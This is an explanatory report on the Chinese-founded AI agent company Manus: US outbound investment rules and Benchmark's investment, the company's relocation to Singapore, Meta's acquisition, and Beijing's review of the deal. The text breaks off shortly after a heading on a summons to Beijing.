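# Manus's move to Singapore and Beijing's warning to AI startups leaving China

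## Manus, its American investor and the US investment rules, 2022 to May 2025

Manus is an AI agent, software that uses an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks, such as research or coding, with little human guidance. A Chinese startup, Butterfly Effect, released it in March 2025 and raised money from an American venture capital firm a month later. The company then moved to Singapore, and in December 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, agreed to buy it for a reported $2 billion or more. China's government ordered the parties to undo the sale in April 2026, and Manus was independent again by October. Founders of other Chinese AI startups now have to consider that order when they think about moving abroad.

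### The company and its product

Xiao Hong founded Butterfly Effect in 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and ran it from offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In 2023 the company released Monica, a browser extension for translating, summarising and drafting text that put several language models made by other companies behind a single interface. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, offered about $30 million for the business in 2024, and Xiao turned it down.

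Work on Manus began in October 2024. By then Xiao had two partners. Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, grew up in Colorado and Beijing and wrote a web browser for the iPhone while at school. Zhang Tao ran the product side.

Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a message, an AI agent such as Manus works in a loop. It sends the user's goal to a language model, which returns a plan. The agent carries out the first step with a tool such as a web browser or a code interpreter, then sends the result back to the model to decide the next step. It repeats this until it has a finished product, such as a report or a working website. The video that launched Manus on 6 March 2025 showed it screening résumés and analysing stocks, and drew more than a million views within twenty hours. Access was by invitation only, and invitation codes resold for more than $1,000. Admirers called the launch a "second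 DeepSeek moment", according to Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025). DeepSeek is the Chinese laboratory whose R1 model had caused some American technology shares to fall sharply earlier that year.

Manus, like Monica, ran on other companies' models. Semafor listed Claude, from the American company Anthropic, along with models from the Chinese company Alibaba and possibly others, some of which Butterfly Effect had fine-tuned (trained further for its own purposes). Most of the company's engineers worked in China, but Anthropic does not offer Claude there, so the company could not simply sell its product in China and instead sought customers in North America, Japan and South Korea. Several Chinese local governments offered to invest in early 2025, but the founders declined because they worried that government money would bring scrutiny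 in Western markets.

### An American round through a Cayman company

Foreign venture funds rarely buy shares in a mainland Chinese startup directly. Chinese law limits foreign ownership in parts of the internet industry, currency controls slow cross-border transfers, and investors prefer shares whose terms they can enforce under English-style company law. They usually invest in a Cayman Islands holding company, which owns a Hong Kong company, which owns a subsidiary on the mainland. That subsidiary either runs the business itself or, where the law bars foreign owners, signs contracts that give it control of a Chinese-owned company and that company's profits. Lawyers call the contractual version a variable interest entity.

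An American fund that invests in such a group buys new shares in the Cayman company. The money passes down the chain of companies as capital or loans and pays salaries in Beijing or Wuhan. To get its money out, the fund sells its Cayman shares, either privately or on a stock exchange after the company lists in Hong Kong or New York. No shares in a mainland company need to change hands. Chinese regulators and bankers use the term red chip for a company that is incorporated outside mainland China but has its business and assets mainly inside. Such a business can plausibly be treated as either Chinese or foreign, which is convenient for it but causes difficulty when a government has to decide which it is.

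Butterfly Effect had a Cayman parent of this kind, according to Semafor. The parent shared the Butterfly Effect name with a Beijing company, Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, and later with a Singapore company that took over the product outside China.

In April 2025 the group raised $75 million at a valuation of $500 million, The Information reported at the time. The valuation was more than sixteen times what ByteDance had offered the year before. Benchmark, a Silicon Valley firm that had backed eBay, Twitter, Uber and Snap early on, led the round, and its partner Chetan Puttagunta joined the board. Three earlier Chinese backers also invested: the internet group Tencent; HSG, formerly the Chinese arm of the American firm Sequoia Capital; and ZhenFund, which had led the company's first round in 2023. Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan, invested too.

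The Information reported that the company's leaders had already discussed a new headquarters outside China, and that they and some investors had talked about splitting the Chinese and global businesses into separate companies, with Manus serving only the global business.

### What the US rules cover

Benchmark invested a little over three months after the United States began restricting deals of this type. President Biden ordered the restrictions in August 2023, and the Treasury's rules, called the Outbound Investment Security Program, took effect on 2 January 2025. In its *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, the Treasury argued that besides money, American investors bring standing, managerial help and access to talent and further finance, and that China could use these for military or intelligence purposes. A Benchmark partner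 on the company's board is a fair example of this kind of support.

The rules bind US persons. According to the law firm Cooley's *US Outbound Investment Enforcement Is Now Live* (2025), these include American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, entities organised in the United States, and anyone physically in the country. American companies also have duties for the foreign entities they control, so the rules still affect a fund in Shanghai with an American parent.

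The investment target must also have a link to China (including Hong Kong and Macau) and work in semiconductors, quantum technology or AI. Incorporation in China is enough for the link, but the Treasury's 2024 draft also counted a headquarters or principal place of business there, or ownership of 50 percent or more by Chinese persons. The final rule also covers some holding companies, such as a Cayman parent with nearly all its business on the mainland. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's summary, an entity is covered if it has a board seat, a stake or certain contractual powers in a Chinese company that does restricted work, and more than half of one of several key financial measures of the entity comes from such companies.

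For AI, the duty depends on what a system is for and how much computing went into training it. According to Mondaq's *Treasury Issues Final China Outbound Investment Rule*, the ban applies to deals connected with developing any AI system trained with more than 10²⁵ computational operations, or more than 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences. Below those thresholds, an investor must notify the Treasury if the training took more than 10²³ operations. For comparison, OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³. Certain uses also trigger the ban or the duty to notify, regardless of how much computing the training took.

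The US rules cover most ways of investing in a company, including buying shares, making loans that convert into shares, and setting up a joint venture. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026) lists the main exceptions, such as publicly traded securities and stakes of up to $2 million as a passive partner in certain funds. None obviously fits a venture firm that leads a funding round and takes a board seat.

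The US Treasury does not approve deals in advance. According to its *Outbound Investment Security Program FAQs* (2025), investors must work out for themselves whether a transaction is banned, requires notice or falls outside the rules. Investors asked for a way to get an opinion on a particular deal, but the Treasury declined to set one up. An investor who concludes that notice is required has 30 days after the deal closes to file it. Cooley puts civil penalties for violations at up to twice the value of the transaction and prison terms for wilful violations at up to 20 years. The Treasury can also force an investor to sell out of a banned deal.

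### Benchmark's two reasons and the Treasury's inquiry

Benchmark filed no notice before the Treasury inquired about the investment. Several large American law firms had told Benchmark that the rules did not cover the investment, Semafor reported, for two reasons. First, Manus trained no AI models and was what the industry calls a wrapper, a product built around existing models. Second, the company was not technically Chinese, since its parent was a Cayman company, its staff worked in the United States, Singapore and Japan as well as China, and its data was stored outside China on servers run by Western companies. Either reason would have been enough, because the rules apply only to companies that both have the Chinese link and do the restricted work.

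The argument that Manus is a wrapper is the stronger of the two, but the label alone does not take it outside the rules. The US Treasury's 2024 definition of an *AI system* covers any software or application that operates "in whole or in part" using an AI model, and Manus fits that definition. The lawyers also had to argue that Butterfly Effect had not developed the models whose training crossed the thresholds. Anthropic almost certainly used more than 10²³ operations to train Claude. If that computing counted towards Manus, the investment was at least notifiable, but if only Butterfly Effect's own fine-tuning counted, the total was probably far below the thresholds.

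Semafor raised a different objection: a company that trained no large models might still advance AI, because much recent progress had come from better ways of running models rather than from larger training runs. Ji had written that the agent showed "emergent capabilities", and in 2024 he had published open models meant to reproduce the reasoning of OpenAI's o1. This is a good criticism of a rule that measures training, but it does not show that Benchmark's lawyers misread the rule.

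The lawyers' second reason looks weaker. The parent was incorporated in the Cayman Islands, but the rules also consider the company's headquarters, its owners and the source of its business. In April 2025 the company still ran its operations from Beijing and Wuhan. Where it kept its data has no obvious bearing on any of these tests. The lawyers may have had ownership and spending figures that helped their case, but the reported argument does not include them.

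On 9 May 2025 Semafor reported that the Treasury had sent Benchmark an inquiry, asking in essence whether the new restrictions covered the investment and, if not, why not. The inquiry came after other investors had attacked the deal in public. Josh Wolfe of Lux Capital wrote that it "makes zero sense", and Delian Asparouhov of Founders Fund called Benchmark's partners assets to China. Benchmark had not yet answered the inquiry, and both it and the Treasury declined to comment.

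Like Benchmark, several of Cooley's own clients received inquiries in the first week of that month, from an enforcement team of three. The Treasury first emailed to request a call about a "confidential and time-sensitive matter", named the deal only on the telephone, and then sent written questions. It asked, among other things, how the investor had considered the rules before investing, so a legal opinion obtained beforehand, such as Benchmark's, was worth having even if the Treasury disagreed with it.

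In *Treasury's Latest Moves* (2025), the law firm Proskauer identified the same two issues, models and nationality, and relayed the view that the case could set an important precedent. The case set no public precedent, and the US government largely lost interest once Manus had moved its headquarters to Singapore.

### The rules since then

The first fine under the program went to a much smaller investor. On 7 October 2026 the Treasury announced that it had fined Amidi, LLC, the parent of the organisation behind the startup investor Plug and Play, $200,000. According to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026), a Chinese fund under Amidi's control put about $92,478 into Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots, on 19 April 2025, the same month as Benchmark's investment, and Amidi failed to notify the Treasury.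 The fine is more than twice the sum invested. The underlying statute allows this because it also sets a fixed maximum, originally $250,000 and since raised for inflation, that applies when it is the higher figure, so even a small investment can lead to a large fine.

Congress put the program into law in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act of December 2025, and on 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed new rules to carry it out. According to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026), the current rules ban some AI investments and require notice of others, while the new rules would ban investing in Chinese companies that develop any AI system, which the proposal calls a "super intelligence system". The rules would exempt deals of $50,000 or less and many financial investments, such as stock purchases,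 as Wiseman and Tang reported in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026).

Neither of Benchmark's reasons would be likely to hold under the new rules. The research firm Rhodium Group, in *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), notes that the computing thresholds disappear and that the new definition includes agent software because it runs on a model. The nationality test would also widen to cover any entity whose management a Chinese person can direct, by contract or otherwise, and any entity whose main business activities are in China, wherever it is formally headquartered. Rhodium thinks the Treasury probably wants to prevent a "Manus 2.0", and recalls that officials struggled to justify the Benchmark review after the company had moved to Singapore. The motive is Rhodium's inference, and the inquiry itself came before the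 move, when the lawyers were relying on the Cayman Islands.

Comments on the proposal are due by 7 December 2026, and the statute requires a final rule by 13 March 2027. Cleary Gottlieb's *New Guidance Issued and Changes Underway for US Outbound Investment Regime* explains that until the new rules take effect, investors remain subject to the existing ones, which Benchmark's lawyers had to interpret.

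## The move to Singapore, June to December 2025

Butterfly Effect moved its headquarters, founders and core engineers to Singapore between May and July 2025. The group had already registered a company there, Butterfly Effect Pte, in August 2023 as a wholly owned subsidiary of its Cayman parent, according to TMTPost's *China's Viral AI Agent Startup Manus Relocates to Singapore*. The Singapore company applied to trademark the name Manus in the United States on 31 March 2025, according to TrademarkDir's *MANUS*. Most of the engineers still worked in Beijing and Wuhan at the time.

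### The steps of the move

The three founders moved to Singapore first, in May, according to The Decoder's *The startup behind Manus AI shuts down its entire China team*, which summarises reporting by The Information. By mid-June Manus was advertising at bus stops and underground stations in Singapore. On 18 June Zhang Tao told the SuperAI conference there, "This company right now is headquartered in Singapore", a remark Malay Mail (2025) took from the South China Morning Post. The company also had offices in Tokyo and California.

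Control of the business passed from Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology to Butterfly Effect Pte at about the same time. Marina Zhang (2026), who studies Chinese innovation at the University of Technology Sydney, dates the change to the middle of 2025. She does not describe the agreements that transferred the code and other rights. Those agreements matter because engineers in Beijing had developed at least part of the technology.

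The company told most of its staff in China last. They learned on Monday 7 July that it was changing its structure, according to Taibo's *Manus cleared Weibo, official website shows 'unavailable in your area'* (2025). TMTPost reported the layoffs the next day, and that night the company told the Chinese news site The Paper that it had adjusted some business teams to improve efficiency (TechNode, 2025). The company offered severance ranging from "N+3" to "2N", where N is one month's pay for each year of service. Chinese law normally requires N, so the terms were fairly generous.

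The company's public presence in China disappeared in the same week. By 11 July its accounts on Weibo and Xiaohongshu, two large Chinese social networks, were empty, though it kept posting on X. On 8 July the company was still promising a Chinese version on its website, but on 11 July visitors from mainland China saw a notice that Manus was not available in their region. Manus had never launched in China, so few people there can have relied on it.

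The promised Chinese version was a joint project with the team behind Qwen, Alibaba's family of openly released models. On 11 March the partners had announced that they would run all of Manus's functions on Qwen models and Chinese computing platforms. Manus deleted its post about the partnership, and a former employee told the Chinese outlet Lanjinger that the project would not go ahead, according to City News Service's *China's AI agent Manus relocates HQ to Singapore* (2025). On 23 July Caixin's *Chinese AI Startups Look Overseas to Cash In on More Mature Markets* (2025) noted that there had been no further news of the project. The evidence that the partners shelved it is therefore limited to the former employee's statement and the lack of news.

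Xiao Hong commented only indirectly. In a post on 10 July, he wrote that competing globally brought many troubles unrelated to the business or its users. He hoped to show that founders born in China could still make a good global product.

### How many people moved

The staff figures in most accounts seem to come from TMTPost's report of 8 July. It put the headcount in China at "around 120" and said that more than 40 core technical employees had moved to Singapore and that the company was offering severance to those who remained. It was unclear whether the 120 included the people who had already moved, so the number facing dismissal was either about 80 or about 120 out of an original 160.

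The first reading is more likely. City News Service, Taibo and Marina Zhang all adopted it, although they may have been interpreting the same sentence. The Decoder's summary adds some separate support because it mentions "several dozen" employees still in China until the previous week, which fits 80 better than 120. The best estimate is that a little over 40 people moved and up to 80 lost their jobs.

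A few employees stayed in China, and Meta's plans for the acquisition included relocating some of them, according to *Manus to Meta*, a blog by the Singapore public relations consultant taocomms. When a reporter for Zhitong Finance (2025) visited the Wuhan office on 30 December, Manus still held the lease, but the space was nearly empty, and the three or four people working there said they were not part of the Manus team. The company had by then rebuilt its workforce elsewhere. On 17 December 2025 it counted 105 people across Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, with a Paris office to follow. A year later it had just over 100 in Singapore alone, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026).

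### The companies left in Beijing

Reports from July 2025 seem to conflict on whether Butterfly Effect had left China. The Decoder wrote that the company had shut down its entire China team, and the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, later wrote that the company had closed its Beijing and Wuhan offices. According to Malay Mail, Lianhe Zaobao reported that Butterfly Effect was still based in China. These accounts can both be true, because a company can lose nearly all its staff and still exist legally. The group also had two companies in Beijing.

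Xiao founded Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology in April 2022 and still held 28 percent of it in early 2025, according to the legal publisher Chambers. Its engineers built the early version of Manus. The second company, Beijing Red Butterfly Technology, dates from July 2023 and belongs entirely to the group's Hong Kong company. Judging by who owned each company, this looks like a variable interest entity arrangement.

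Neither company was winding down as the founders left. In May 2025 Beijing Red Butterfly doubled its registered capital from $10 million to $20 million and made Xiao its legal representative, who can sign for a company under Chinese law, according to Taibo's *Manus affiliated company Beijing Red Butterfly Technology increases capital by 100%* (2025). Registered capital is money that the owners commit to pay in, so the increase does not prove that they paid the extra $10 million, but owners who plan to close a company have little reason to commit more.

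Beijing Butterfly Effect, which had first developed Manus, also remained in China with few staff after the Manus business left. In January 2026, The Wire China (2026) found that the company's Monica.cn, the Chinese version of the group's older browser assistant, was still running. Corporate records showed that Xiao was still a legal representative in Beijing.

The Financial Times described Beijing Butterfly Effect as a "sister company" of Manus, according to EqualOcean's *China Reviews Meta's $2bn Acquisition of AI Platform Manus*. This is more accurate than calling it Manus's Chinese parent, as some later accounts do, because the Cayman company owned the Singapore company outright. Beijing Butterfly Effect had no shares in the Singapore company, but it had developed part of what that company was selling.

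### Why the company left

Butterfly Effect did not have to move to get Benchmark's money, because Benchmark had already invested. Moving in the summer also could not change the legal status of the April deal, which under the US outbound investment rules depends on what the company was at the time of the deal. The founders were already discussing a foreign headquarters in April, before the Treasury's inquiry became public, so the Internet Governance Project oversimplifies when it treats the whole relocation as an effort to conform to those rules after Benchmark invested.

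The move helped the company answer the inquiry, because it supported the argument of Benchmark's lawyers that Manus was not really Chinese. US officials also asked Manus whether Communist Party cadres had visited its offices and whether its agent ran on Chinese foundation models, according to the Miami Herald's *China's Meta backlash renders Manus Model 'officially dead'*, a Bloomberg report of April 2026. A public promise to run everything on Qwen would have made the second question awkward to answer. This may be why Manus dropped the project, though only the timing suggests it.

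Future investors probably mattered more. Each new American investment would raise the same legal questions, and a company run from Singapore could answer them more easily. T. K. Lin wrote in *Has China become too risky a home for AI startups?* (July 2025) that venture firms answer to their own investors, some of whom dislike a Chinese headquarters whatever the law permits. A foreign buyer would have similar worries. Manus changed its headquarters and staff but kept its Chinese shareholders. Some startups went further to satisfy American investors. HeyGen, which makes AI video software, moved from Shenzhen to Los Angeles and asked its Chinese investors to sell their stakes to American ones, according to TMTPost.

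Manus also needed access to Claude and other American models. Shen Meng of the investment firm Xiang Song Capital told TMTPost that limits on using such models from China hurt agent companies more than model developers, because an agent depends on many models made by others. Some of Manus's customers abroad were wary of Chinese software. A Singapore address helped with both problems, although the product still came from China.

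Sources disagree about whether access to chips was a reason for the move. A person close to the company told TMTPost that a shortage of advanced Nvidia processors had slowed its work, and Lin called chips a major factor. Manus denied this, saying it did not need such chips because it did not develop large language models. The denial is broadly convincing, because Manus mostly paid to use other companies' models, but it was also convenient, since Benchmark's main defence was that Manus trained no models.

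The company's explanation, efficiency, accounts for little of this. A company might well cut staff after a drop in usage like Manus's, which Malay Mail put at 20 million monthly users in March and about 10 million in May. But Butterfly Effect was hiring in Singapore, Japan and the United States at the same time, with Singapore salaries starting at around $8,000 a month.

### The attempt to train a model

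According to the Bloomberg report, Manus had been trying to train a smaller model in-house, starting from Chinese open-source models. The report's unnamed sources said that US scrutiny curtailed the effort, that costs then rose sharply, and that this forced Manus to look for a buyer.

The first part is plausible, since a small in-house model could have done the agent's routine steps for less than Manus was paying to use other companies' models. But it would also have weakened the claim that Manus trained no models, and building it on Chinese open-source models would have raised the same question US officials were asking.

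The claim that Manus had to sell has less support. On 17 December the company announced $100 million in annual recurring revenue, eight months after launch, and growth of more than 20 percent a month. It may still have been losing a great deal of money, since the revenue figure doesn't show what it was paying for models. But a company growing that fast can usually raise more from investors, and Marina Zhang writes that the founders moved partly to pursue a sale worth billions. Rising costs may have made Meta's offer more attractive even if Manus had other options.

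### Singapore washing and the earlier companies

Critics call it "Singapore washing" when a Chinese-founded company moves its headquarters to Singapore so that governments, investors and customers will stop treating it as Chinese. The practice began to spread near the end of Donald Trump's first presidency, according to Reuters' *Chinese Firms Relocate to Singapore to Avoid Trade Tensions* (2025). Nobody publishes an official count, but InCorp, a firm that helps companies relocate, told Reuters that inquiries from Chinese companies had risen by 15 to 20 percent in a year.

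ByteDance began building TikTok's international headquarters in Singapore around 2020, and the clothing retailer Shein moved its headquarters there from Nanjing in 2021. Shein went further in legal terms than Manus later did by deregistering its original Nanjing parent company in April 2023, as The Wire China (2023) reported. PDD, which owns the shopping platform Temu, chose Ireland instead.

American officials still treated TikTok and Shein as Chinese. Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or face a ban, even though TikTok had a Singaporean chief executive and did not operate in mainland China. Shein failed to list its shares in New York or London, and it still had to seek Beijing's approval for its listing plans after moving to Singapore.

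Shein still depended on China for nearly everything it sold. *The 'Singapore-washing' strategy starts to unwind* (Ang, 2026) reports that it buys from almost 10,000 suppliers in Guangdong province. Many companies that announce a move to Singapore also keep or even expand their mainland operations, but Manus was closing its teams in China, according to Asia Tech Review's *Manus is moving to Singapore to get access to Nvidia tech again*. Xin Sun of King's College London told Ang that the strategy is credible only for companies, such as Manus, that completely cut their operational ties with China.

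But the same thoroughness made the move more worrying to Beijing. When Shein left, its factories and jobs stayed in Guangdong. Kam (2026), in *Global China, China-Shedding and Southeast Asia's Regulatory Challenge*, points out that an AI company's sensitive asset is its research capacity, meaning its engineers, know-how and intellectual property. By moving some 40 engineers, Manus took most of what the Chinese government might have wanted to keep. Marina Zhang argues that Manus crossed a red line by hollowing out its Chinese operations to win a higher valuation abroad. Her essay appeared after Beijing had begun looking into the Meta sale, when the red line was easier to see than it had been in July.

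In July 2025 the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke warned in *Manus AI's 'de-China' playbook is a trap* that this kind of rebranding almost never works. She argued that Washington would probably remain suspicious, as it had with TikTok and HeyGen, and that trying to shed the company's origins risked a backlash at home because Chinese state-backed media had celebrated Manus so loudly. In an article that week, Taibo was already asking resentfully why a product born in China was not available there. Other Chinese commentators accused the company of running away, according to the Internet Governance Project, while many investors and founders saw a new way to reach American capital.

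On 18 December, less than two weeks before news of the Meta purchase, Reuters included Manus in its article on the trend. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told Reuters that low-profile businesses such as family offices and trading companies found it easier to avoid attention. Manus, by contrast, had become famous within a day of its launch.

### Beijing's reported consent

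Chinese officials did not publicly object that summer, but Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that they had objected in private. It said that the transfer of staff in July had alarmed officials in Beijing, who eventually accepted the departure on condition that Manus keep close ties to China's domestic AI industry. If so, the founders had reason to think they had settled the matter before Meta became involved.

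This account is plausible but thinly sourced. Bloomberg did not name its sources, and it published the account nine months after the events and two days after Beijing ordered the sale undone. By then, someone close to the founders might have wanted to show that the founders had left with permission, and someone close to the government might have wanted to show that the founders had broken a promise. The article does not identify the officials or the agency, give a date for the agreement, or explain what "close ties" required.

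The other evidence is mixed. Two companies remained in Beijing, and Tencent and the other Chinese investors kept their shares, which is consistent with a promise to maintain ties but also with having no reason to cut them. The block on Chinese users and the shelving of the Qwen project are harder to reconcile with such a promise, although both may have come before the agreement. The Financial Times reported in January 2026 that China's commerce ministry was examining whether the relocation itself had needed an export licence. That would be strange if the government had formally approved the move, but less so if there was only an informal understanding, perhaps with a different agency.

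Singapore's national development minister, Chee Hong Tat, said in July 2026 that a company's home government decides whether it may leave, according to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026). If Beijing did give permission in 2025, the condition attached would have been hard to reconcile with a sale to Meta. One of Bloomberg's sources thought the understanding may have ended with that sale.

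## Meta's purchase and Beijing's review, December 2025 to March 2026

On Monday 29 December 2025, Meta announced that it was buying Manus. Meta planned to keep selling the agent as a subscription and to build it into its own products, including the Meta AI assistant. Manus told customers that it would stay in Singapore and that Xiao Hong's team would keep making its own decisions.

### The price and the terms

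Manus was growing quickly when Meta approached it. Besides the $100 million in annual recurring revenue it announced that month, the company reported a run rate of $125 million, according to Fortune (2025). The run rate had been about $90 million in August. Both measures project income over a full year, but recurring revenue counts only subscriptions while a run rate usually counts all income, so the difference probably came from customers who paid for extra use.

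The Wall Street Journal reported that the company was also seeking a new funding round at a valuation of about $2 billion. This makes it less likely that rising costs had forced the founders to sell, although Manus had not yet raised the money. The newspaper's sources gave a milder reason for the sale. *Meta pays $3 billion for Manus AI* (The Decoder, 2025) summarises their view that Manus would have struggled to expand worldwide without a large platform as a partner.

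Neither company disclosed the price, and Davis Polk, the law firm that advised Meta, gave no figure in its notice, *Meta Platforms acquisition of Manus AI*. Press estimates range from $2 billion to $3 billion, partly because they count different things. The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg's *Meta to Buy Manus, an AI Startup With Chinese Roots* (2025) both put the deal at more than $2 billion. The Journal later reported that it consisted of $2.5 billion for the company and $500 million to retain employees, which The Decoder added together to reach $3 billion. The retention money does not belong in the purchase price, because it pays employees to stay and does not pay shareholders for their shares.

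A later buyback also points to the lower end of the range. Some of the former investors bought Manus back for $2 billion in August 2026, according to Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). A buyback under government orders does not have to match the original price, but "more than $2 billion" is still the best-supported figure. If Meta paid $2 billion, the price was four times the April valuation, sixteen times the annual run rate and about $19 million for each of Manus's 105 employees.

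Meta opened talks with Manus in mid-December, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pushed to finish before the new year. They agreed on a deal in about ten days, according to Bloomberg. Some reports in January still described the acquisition as planned, but The Information reported that it had closed in 2025. Buyers of large companies often wait months between signing and closing while regulators examine the deal, but Meta already owned Manus when China's government announced its review.

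The sellers also received their money quickly. Benchmark, which Caixin identifies as the largest shareholder before the sale, passed its proceeds on to the investors in its funds. Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG had received their payouts too, according to Bloomberg's *Xi tests China’s reach by blocking already-done Meta deal*, published in April 2026.

Meta had promised to buy out Manus's Chinese shareholders. It told Nikkei Asia that there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI" and that Manus would end its services and operations in China, eWeek's *Meta Makes $2 Billion Bet on AI Agents With Manus Acquisition* reported. The promise was meant mainly to reassure Washington. Manus had already blocked users in China, so ending services there mainly affected people who used Monica.cn. Meta spokesman Andy Stone told The Wire China that Meta would wind that service down, but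 did not say when.

In January The Wire China could not establish which company in the group was party to the sale, or whether Meta now owned Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology. It said the deal might have been an "acquihire", in which a buyer pays mainly for a company's staff and does not take a majority stake. The payouts to shareholders and the later buyback make an ordinary purchase of the business much more likely.

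All three founders were still Chinese citizens, according to Singapore registry documents that The Wire China examined. Xiao became a vice-president at Meta and was to report to its chief operating officer, Javier Olivan.

### Why founders saw a model

The sale showed other Chinese founders that moving to Singapore could be profitable. Meta paid more than sixty times what ByteDance had offered in 2024. Investors who had bought shares in April roughly quadrupled their money in eight months, without waiting for a stock exchange listing.

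Xiao had explained the commercial reasoning on a podcast earlier in 2025. He said users abroad might pay five times as much for software as Chinese users, and could pay in dollars. Venture capital was also shrinking in China, so startups there had fewer ways to finance their growth.

The route also seemed to have satisfied American officials, who had largely lost interest in Benchmark's investment after the move. Access to American models was a separate problem. In 2025, Anthropic had stopped selling to majority-Chinese-owned companies, wherever they were located. Chris McGuire, who helped design US chip and investment restrictions in the Biden administration, told The Wire China that Manus would have lost its core product if it had remained Chinese. Under Meta's ownership, Manus was no longer at risk from Anthropic's rule.

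SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that other startups were already copying the move to Singapore. In January The Information described a sale like Manus's as "a popular exit path" for founders. Founders probably hoped for such a sale more often than they achieved one, since Bloomberg called Meta's purchase a rare American acquisition of an Asian technology company. Hank Yuan, co-founder of a Shenzhen startup building an agent for the global market, told The Information that every AI founder he knew was paying attention to Manus.

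### Critics in China

Cui Fan, a trade law professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing and an adviser to the commerce ministry, published an influential early criticism on WeChat on 3 January. He wrote that US investment restrictions had "undoubtedly" driven Manus to shed its Chinese connections step by step, and that he had not expected them to have such an effect. He called for an investigation into whether the deal had broken China's rules on technology exports.

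Cui's argument gave officials a reason to examine a sale between companies outside mainland China without treating the Singapore company as Chinese. He thought regulators should focus less on what the Singapore or Cayman company sold to Meta than on which technologies the group's companies in China had earlier transferred abroad, and when and how they had done so. He also noted that the early research had taken place in China, that the founders still controlled the Beijing company, and that nobody had confirmed that the core team had given up Chinese nationality.

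Other critics argued that the sale had robbed China of valuable AI technology and handed it to the country's biggest geopolitical rival, according to Bloomberg. Zhang wrote that the Chinese state saw such a transfer as a "malicious loss of strategic technology", though she did not attribute the phrase to any official. The Wall Street Journal reported that some officials who had earlier held up Manus as proof of China's ability in AI were frustrated to see an American company acquire the work of Chinese engineers.

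How much technology China lost is debatable. The main language model inside Manus was American, and the engineers in Beijing had built the software around it. Zhang argues that this software is a core asset because it improves as it absorbs users' behaviour, and that it came from China's engineering practices and data. She is right about the early engineering, but her point about data is weaker because Manus had never launched in China. eWeek's *Beijing Fears AI 'Brain Drain'* (2026) cites a Financial Times source who said that people in Beijing did not widely consider the product a core technology. Meta placed Xiao under its chief operating officer, not in its AI research laboratory, which also suggests that it wanted a working product, although Bloomberg later wrote that Manus executives had joined Meta's high-profile AI team.

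The worry about precedent is more convincing. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told The Wire China that Beijing was less concerned about Meta than about such deals encouraging the transfer of talent and know-how developed in China. Winston Ma, who teaches at New York University School of Law, told the Financial Times that allowing the sale could lead more startups to relocate. In *China Essentials* (2026), the German think tank MERICS also saw fear of an exodus of AI technology as a motive for the probe.

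The Internet Governance Project described a related grievance, that companies could leave for the United States after benefiting from Chinese talent and policy support. This only partly fits Manus, which had drawn on engineers trained in China but whose founders had turned down local government money. American comments must have added to the resentment. McGuire said that the United States used restrictions partly to get China's best people and companies to "actually defect to our side".

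### The commerce ministry's statement of 8 January

The government made no public comment for more than a week after the announcement. In the meantime, the South China Morning Post and the Financial Times cited unnamed sources who said commerce ministry officials were looking at the deal. Two people told the South China Morning Post that intervention was likely, but the Financial Times reported that the review was at an early stage and might never become a formal investigation.

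On 8 January, commerce ministry spokesman He Yadong told a South China Morning Post reporter at a regular briefing that the government had always supported mutually beneficial international business and technological cooperation. He added that companies must comply with Chinese law when they invest overseas, export technology, transfer data across borders or take part in cross-border mergers. The ministry would work with other departments to assess whether the acquisition was consistent with the laws on export control, technology import and export, and overseas investment, according to Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry comments on investigation of Meta's acquisition of Manus* (2026).

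He Yadong did not set a deadline, accuse Meta or Manus of breaking any law, or mention national security. Unnamed people quoted the same day in Bloomberg's *China Reviews Meta’s $2 Billion Deal to Buy AI Startup Manus* (2026) said the review included possible national security implications.

English reports differ on one of the laws he named. Liao (2026), in *China to Look Into Meta’s Acquisition of AI Startup Manus, Ministry Says*, wrote that the ministry would consider the rules on "foreign investment", while Xinhua's version has "overseas investment". Foreign investment rules apply when foreigners invest in China. Overseas investment rules apply when people or companies in China put money or other assets abroad, for example into a company in Singapore. Xinhua is the state news agency, and the full translation in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal* also uses "overseas investment".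 The ministry was therefore asking mainly how the business had left China, much as Cui had recommended five days earlier.

Geopolitechs expected the commerce ministry to lead the review, probably with help from the NDRC (the state planning agency) and the Cyberspace Administration, which assesses data transfers abroad. The market regulator could also join if the sale raised competition concerns. It had sometimes approved mergers on condition that the companies did not discriminate against Chinese customers, so Meta's promise to end Manus's services in China may itself have irritated officials in Beijing.

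Geopolitechs wrote that China might not penalise Manus, because the company seemed to have left completely and harsh treatment could frighten other technology companies. Chris Miller, author of the semiconductor history *Chip War*, similarly told The Wire China that Beijing would damage the industry it was trying to build if it deterred startups from expanding abroad.

### The summons to Beijing and the exit bans

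Meta and Manus began combining their operations before Beijing finished its review, which made the sale increasingly hard to reverse. By late April, Manus employees had moved into Meta's offices in Singapore, and one of Bloomberg's sources said Meta had already built the startup's code into its own services.

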